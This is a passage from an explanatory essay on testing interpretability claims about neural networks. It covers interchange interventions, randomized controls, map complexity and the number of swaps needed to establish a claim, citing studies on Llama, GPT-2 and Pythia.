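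A control with all the weights randomized shows what the architecture and the fitting procedure can produce without training. Randomizing only one block of layers shows whether the result depends on what that block learned. Testing a partly trained network shows whether the match appears before the ability it is supposed to explain.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a comparison a low bar. A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, and a map may rely on any of them, so a network that learned the task with a different algorithm may still pass.

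We can test such a claim by fitting rival algorithms to the same trained network with the same class of maps. A nonsensical rival is especially useful, because if it scores high, a high score is weak evidence for the original claim. The supposed carry in Llama failed this check because maps could make it change sums by 3 as easily as by 10. The rival must conflict with the claim, however. "Left equality" matches any network that implements "both equalities", so its success doesn't count against "both equalities". The check is also limited to the rivals we think of.

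### New inputs, removal and the cost of the map

A map with many parameters can memorise the swaps used to fit it. Testing it on new pairs of inputs detects this. Testing it on new kinds of input, such as unfamiliar names, also detects a map that depends on details of the original inputs. Neither test detects a map that has itself learned the algorithm's rule, as Sutter and colleagues found with untrained perceptrons.

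We can also test whether the network depends on the subspace we found by replacing the subspace's contents with a constant, such as their average over many inputs. If the network's behavior doesn't change, the subspace was probably unused, as with the carry in Llama. If the subspace holds B1 and nothing else, the answer should stop depending on the first pair but still depend on the second. This prediction is more specific than a general loss of accuracy, which we would also see if we had removed something else the task requires.

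Removal can wrongly count against a genuine variable, because another pathway may take over when one is missing.

Another safeguard is to charge for the complexity of the map. Suppose a network lacks the algorithm, and any given map gets each swap right with probability one half, independently of the others. If k bits are enough to specify any map we allow, there are at most 2ᵏ maps. The chance that at least one of them gets all n swaps right is then at most

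2ᵏ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ.

In the proof that any algorithm can match, the map constructed for the two-neuron layer has to record 240 yes/no answers to pass 240 swaps. Its success is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm, because the map records at least one bit for every swap it passes. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 angles, which take 1,200 bits at ten bits each. The rotations that matched hierarchical equality perfectly had to fit 640,000 swaps, far more than the number of bits that specify them, so luck can't explain their success.

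This calculation rules out luck, but it doesn't rule out a map that is short because the rule it has learned is simple, like equality. We therefore also have to compare the map's complexity with the algorithm's. If the map is about as complex as the algorithm we claim to have found, it may contain that algorithm. And if we counted only the algorithm's complexity, we could make any claim look simple by moving steps into the map. This happened with the circuit M*, which has no separate variable for the second pair until the map computes one.

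*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a total of this kind. One part is how much description the network's components and the way they fit together require, which depends only on the network. The other is how hard the components are to interpret, which depends on what the interpreter already finds simple. Researchers can disagree about the second part, so they should agree on how to measure it before they compare maps.

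### Judging a map by its predictions

Geiger and colleagues, who introduced M*, accept any match as an implementation. But they would rather judge a map by whether it helps predict what a system will do with other inputs or after more training.

Suppose we have located "the second pair matches" in a network that has been given only shapes and faces, and we now give it arrows. Our explanation predicts the right answer only if two matching arrows put the network in the state we labelled "match". This is likely if the network uses that state to represent sameness, but we have no reason to expect it if we assembled the state from unrelated features to give the right results on the known swaps. On this view, linear maps have no special status. They are a good choice where they lead to good predictions, but other systems or tasks may need other kinds of map.

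Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a network's variables helps predict its mistakes. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. For each task, they used distributed alignment search on ordinary inputs to locate a variable. They then changed the inputs in two ways that shouldn't matter to the task but made the model less accurate, such as writing prices in lira instead of dollars, and tried to predict which of the model's answers to the changed inputs were right.

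Their most successful method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new input and record the subspace that holds the variable.
2. Copy this subspace into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.
4. The higher this count, the more likely the model's answer to the new input is to be right.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. For methods with several versions, the table gives the best score.

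| Task | Change to the inputs | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Swapping the variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect-object identification | Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts | Different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
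| Multiple-choice exam | Distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction | Longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Swapping the variable gave the best predictions in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The advantage came mostly from the changed inputs. The probe did better on ordinary price questions, scoring 0.96 against 0.91, but its score fell to 0.63 when the currency changed.

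This only partly supports the argument from prediction. Huang and colleagues used only rotations, so they did not test whether a more flexible map with an equally high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would predict worse. Their data also suggest that a high IIA isn't enough for good predictions. Predictions generally improved as IIA rose, until IIA approached 1, but some subspaces in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted poorly on changed inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

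### A useful summary or the true mechanism

One worry about this criterion is that a description can predict well without being a true account of the steps. The algorithm for the multiple-choice exam covers only the format the questions share, not how the model works out the answer to a question about law or algebra. It still predicted mistakes better than the alternatives when there was distracting text. In the instruction task, the model's confidence predicted best, although a confidence score doesn't describe a mechanism.

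Geiger and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which a network follows the "both equalities" algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm with this exception built in matches the network perfectly. But the version without it is simpler and allows us to call the exception a mistake. If we prefer the simpler version because it is more useful, we seem to have given up on describing what the network really does.

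*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers a stated set of questions about the network, including questions about interventions, and rejects the search for one true algorithm. We can check the answers, and the explanation is acceptable if it answers the stated questions accurately.

This is a good reply as long as the questions match the claim. Someone who claims only to predict mistakes can leave out the intermediate steps. Someone who claims that a network *implements* an algorithm has to include questions about interventions on those steps, and a summary that gets the steps wrong will then make wrong predictions. Prediction also doesn't always favour the simpler description. If the network keeps making its one mistake, only the description that includes the exception predicts it. But if two descriptions agree on every question in the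 set, the evidence can't distinguish them, and a realist will still want to know which is true.

### Testing the scores themselves

We can estimate the pass rates in the definition of emptiness by applying a score to systems whose correct explanation we already know. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues did this in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) with more than thirty scores and ten simulated systems, including a gas of particles, a 1970s microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they wrote a correct high-level explanation and a map, then created invalid cases by breaking the model, the explanation or the map.

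Scores based on interventions separated valid from invalid explanations more reliably than scores based on matching outputs, similar geometry or readable variables. Méloux and colleagues then built six small cases in which a wrong explanation agrees with the system in ordinary runs. Their version of IIA detected the wrong explanation in only two of them.

One of the cases it missed involves a hidden backup path. The explanation says that x determines m and m determines y. The system actually computes

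y = m or (a ⊕ b),

where ⊕ gives 1 if a and b differ. In ordinary runs a and b are both 0, so the path does nothing, and no swap of m reveals it. We have to change a and b, which the explanation leaves out because it assumes they are irrelevant.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose a new score, the *causal abstraction error*, which detected all six failures. To compute it, they sample interventions on the explanation's variables, sometimes also randomly change the variables the explanation leaves out, and average the resulting disagreement.

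However, whether some of these cases are failures depends on how we read the claim. In another case that IIA missed, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, and they agree after every swap of m. The explanation is wrong if m must have the same units in both, but if C allows rescaling, the explanation is correct and IIA gave the right result.

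Two other results are surprising given the usual definition of IIA. In one, the explanation is wrong only for a value of m that no input produces. Swapping m between real runs can't produce that value either, yet IIA detected the error. In the other, x determines y directly according to the explanation, but in the system x affects y only through m. Swapping m should reveal this error immediately, but IIA missed it. Méloux and colleagues must have used a different version of the score, so their count of two out of six may not apply to IIA as most researchers use it.

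About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the wrong explanations. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share of interventions for which the explanation is wrong. If an explanation is wrong for one intervention in a hundred, we need about 300 random interventions for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. In the compiled transformers, the number needed depended on how rare the error was and not on the size of the network.

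The results apply to a map someone has already supplied. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't stop anyone from designing a map complicated enough to pass. They also designed the six small cases themselves, and only two of their ten main systems have any left-out variables to test.

### How much data a claim near its threshold needs

Claims about real networks usually include a threshold, such as "these attention heads carry the variable in more than 90% of swaps". *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many swaps it takes to establish such a claim. It considers procedures in which data is collected until the claim can be asserted, and in which the probability of asserting a false claim is at most α.

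Let τ be the threshold and μ the true success rate. The evidence we can expect from each swap is

D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)),

and any such procedure that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs at least ln(1/α)/D swaps on average. For τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this gives:

| True success rate | Least number of swaps, on average |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 180 |
| 91% | about 5,200 |
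| 90.5% | about 21,000 |

Near the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the resources required. The procedures that He and colleagues tried on GPT-2 models and small recurrent networks needed 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

Researchers often just measure the success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it is above the threshold. With 100 prompts and a rate near 90%, random variation is about 3 percentage points. In the GPT-2 models, when a claim's true success rate was half a point below the threshold, this check still accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Even if the check accepted every true claim, with a 38% false-pass rate, a pass would raise the probability that a claim is true from 0.2 to only about 0.40.

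He and colleagues then tested claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. They registered each claim, the candidate sets of heads and the expected number of swaps before collecting the data. Of 223 claims of the form "some set of at most k heads is enough", they established 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps each. The number of swaps fell within the predicted range for 89% of them.

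The claim that no smaller set is enough takes much more testing, because one example can't establish it. Ruling out each head on its own in a model took about 1,000 swaps, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. A paper that reports "the circuit has three heads" claims both that those heads are enough and that no smaller set is, but may have evidence only for the first claim.

More data can make us certain of a score, but the claim it supports may still be uninformative. With enough swaps, we could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a reversible network matches an untrained Pythia model to an algorithm, and still learn nothing about how the model works.

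### One claim, rewritten

Consider the claim "Pythia-410M solves indirect-object identification by working out which name is repeated". No single result would refute it, because its defender could always try another layer or a more flexible map. A version that we can refute might read:

> In Pythia-410M, five runs of distributed alignment search at the middle layer and the last token will find a rotation with eight coordinates that encode which name is repeated. We will fit the rotations on one list of names, keep the best, and test it on 2,000 swaps with names from another list. In more than 90% of these swaps, the model will choose the name that the algorithm predicts. Replacing the eight coordinates with their average values will reduce the model's task accuracy to below 60%.

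The numbers are only examples, but researchers have to choose them before the fit. They should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, and on the trained model with a nonsensical algorithm in which the place mentioned in the sentence determines the answer. If either scored as high as the real claim, passing the test would be no reason to believe the claim, though it could still be true.

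A score of 85% on the new names would refute the claim. If the true rate were above 90%, a result that low would practically never happen in 2,000 independent swaps. The claim would also be false if the model still got 95% of its answers right without the eight coordinates. Someone defending the claim could then propose a weaker one, for example that the model has a second copy of the variable elsewhere, but would have to say where the copy is and test the weaker claim on new data.
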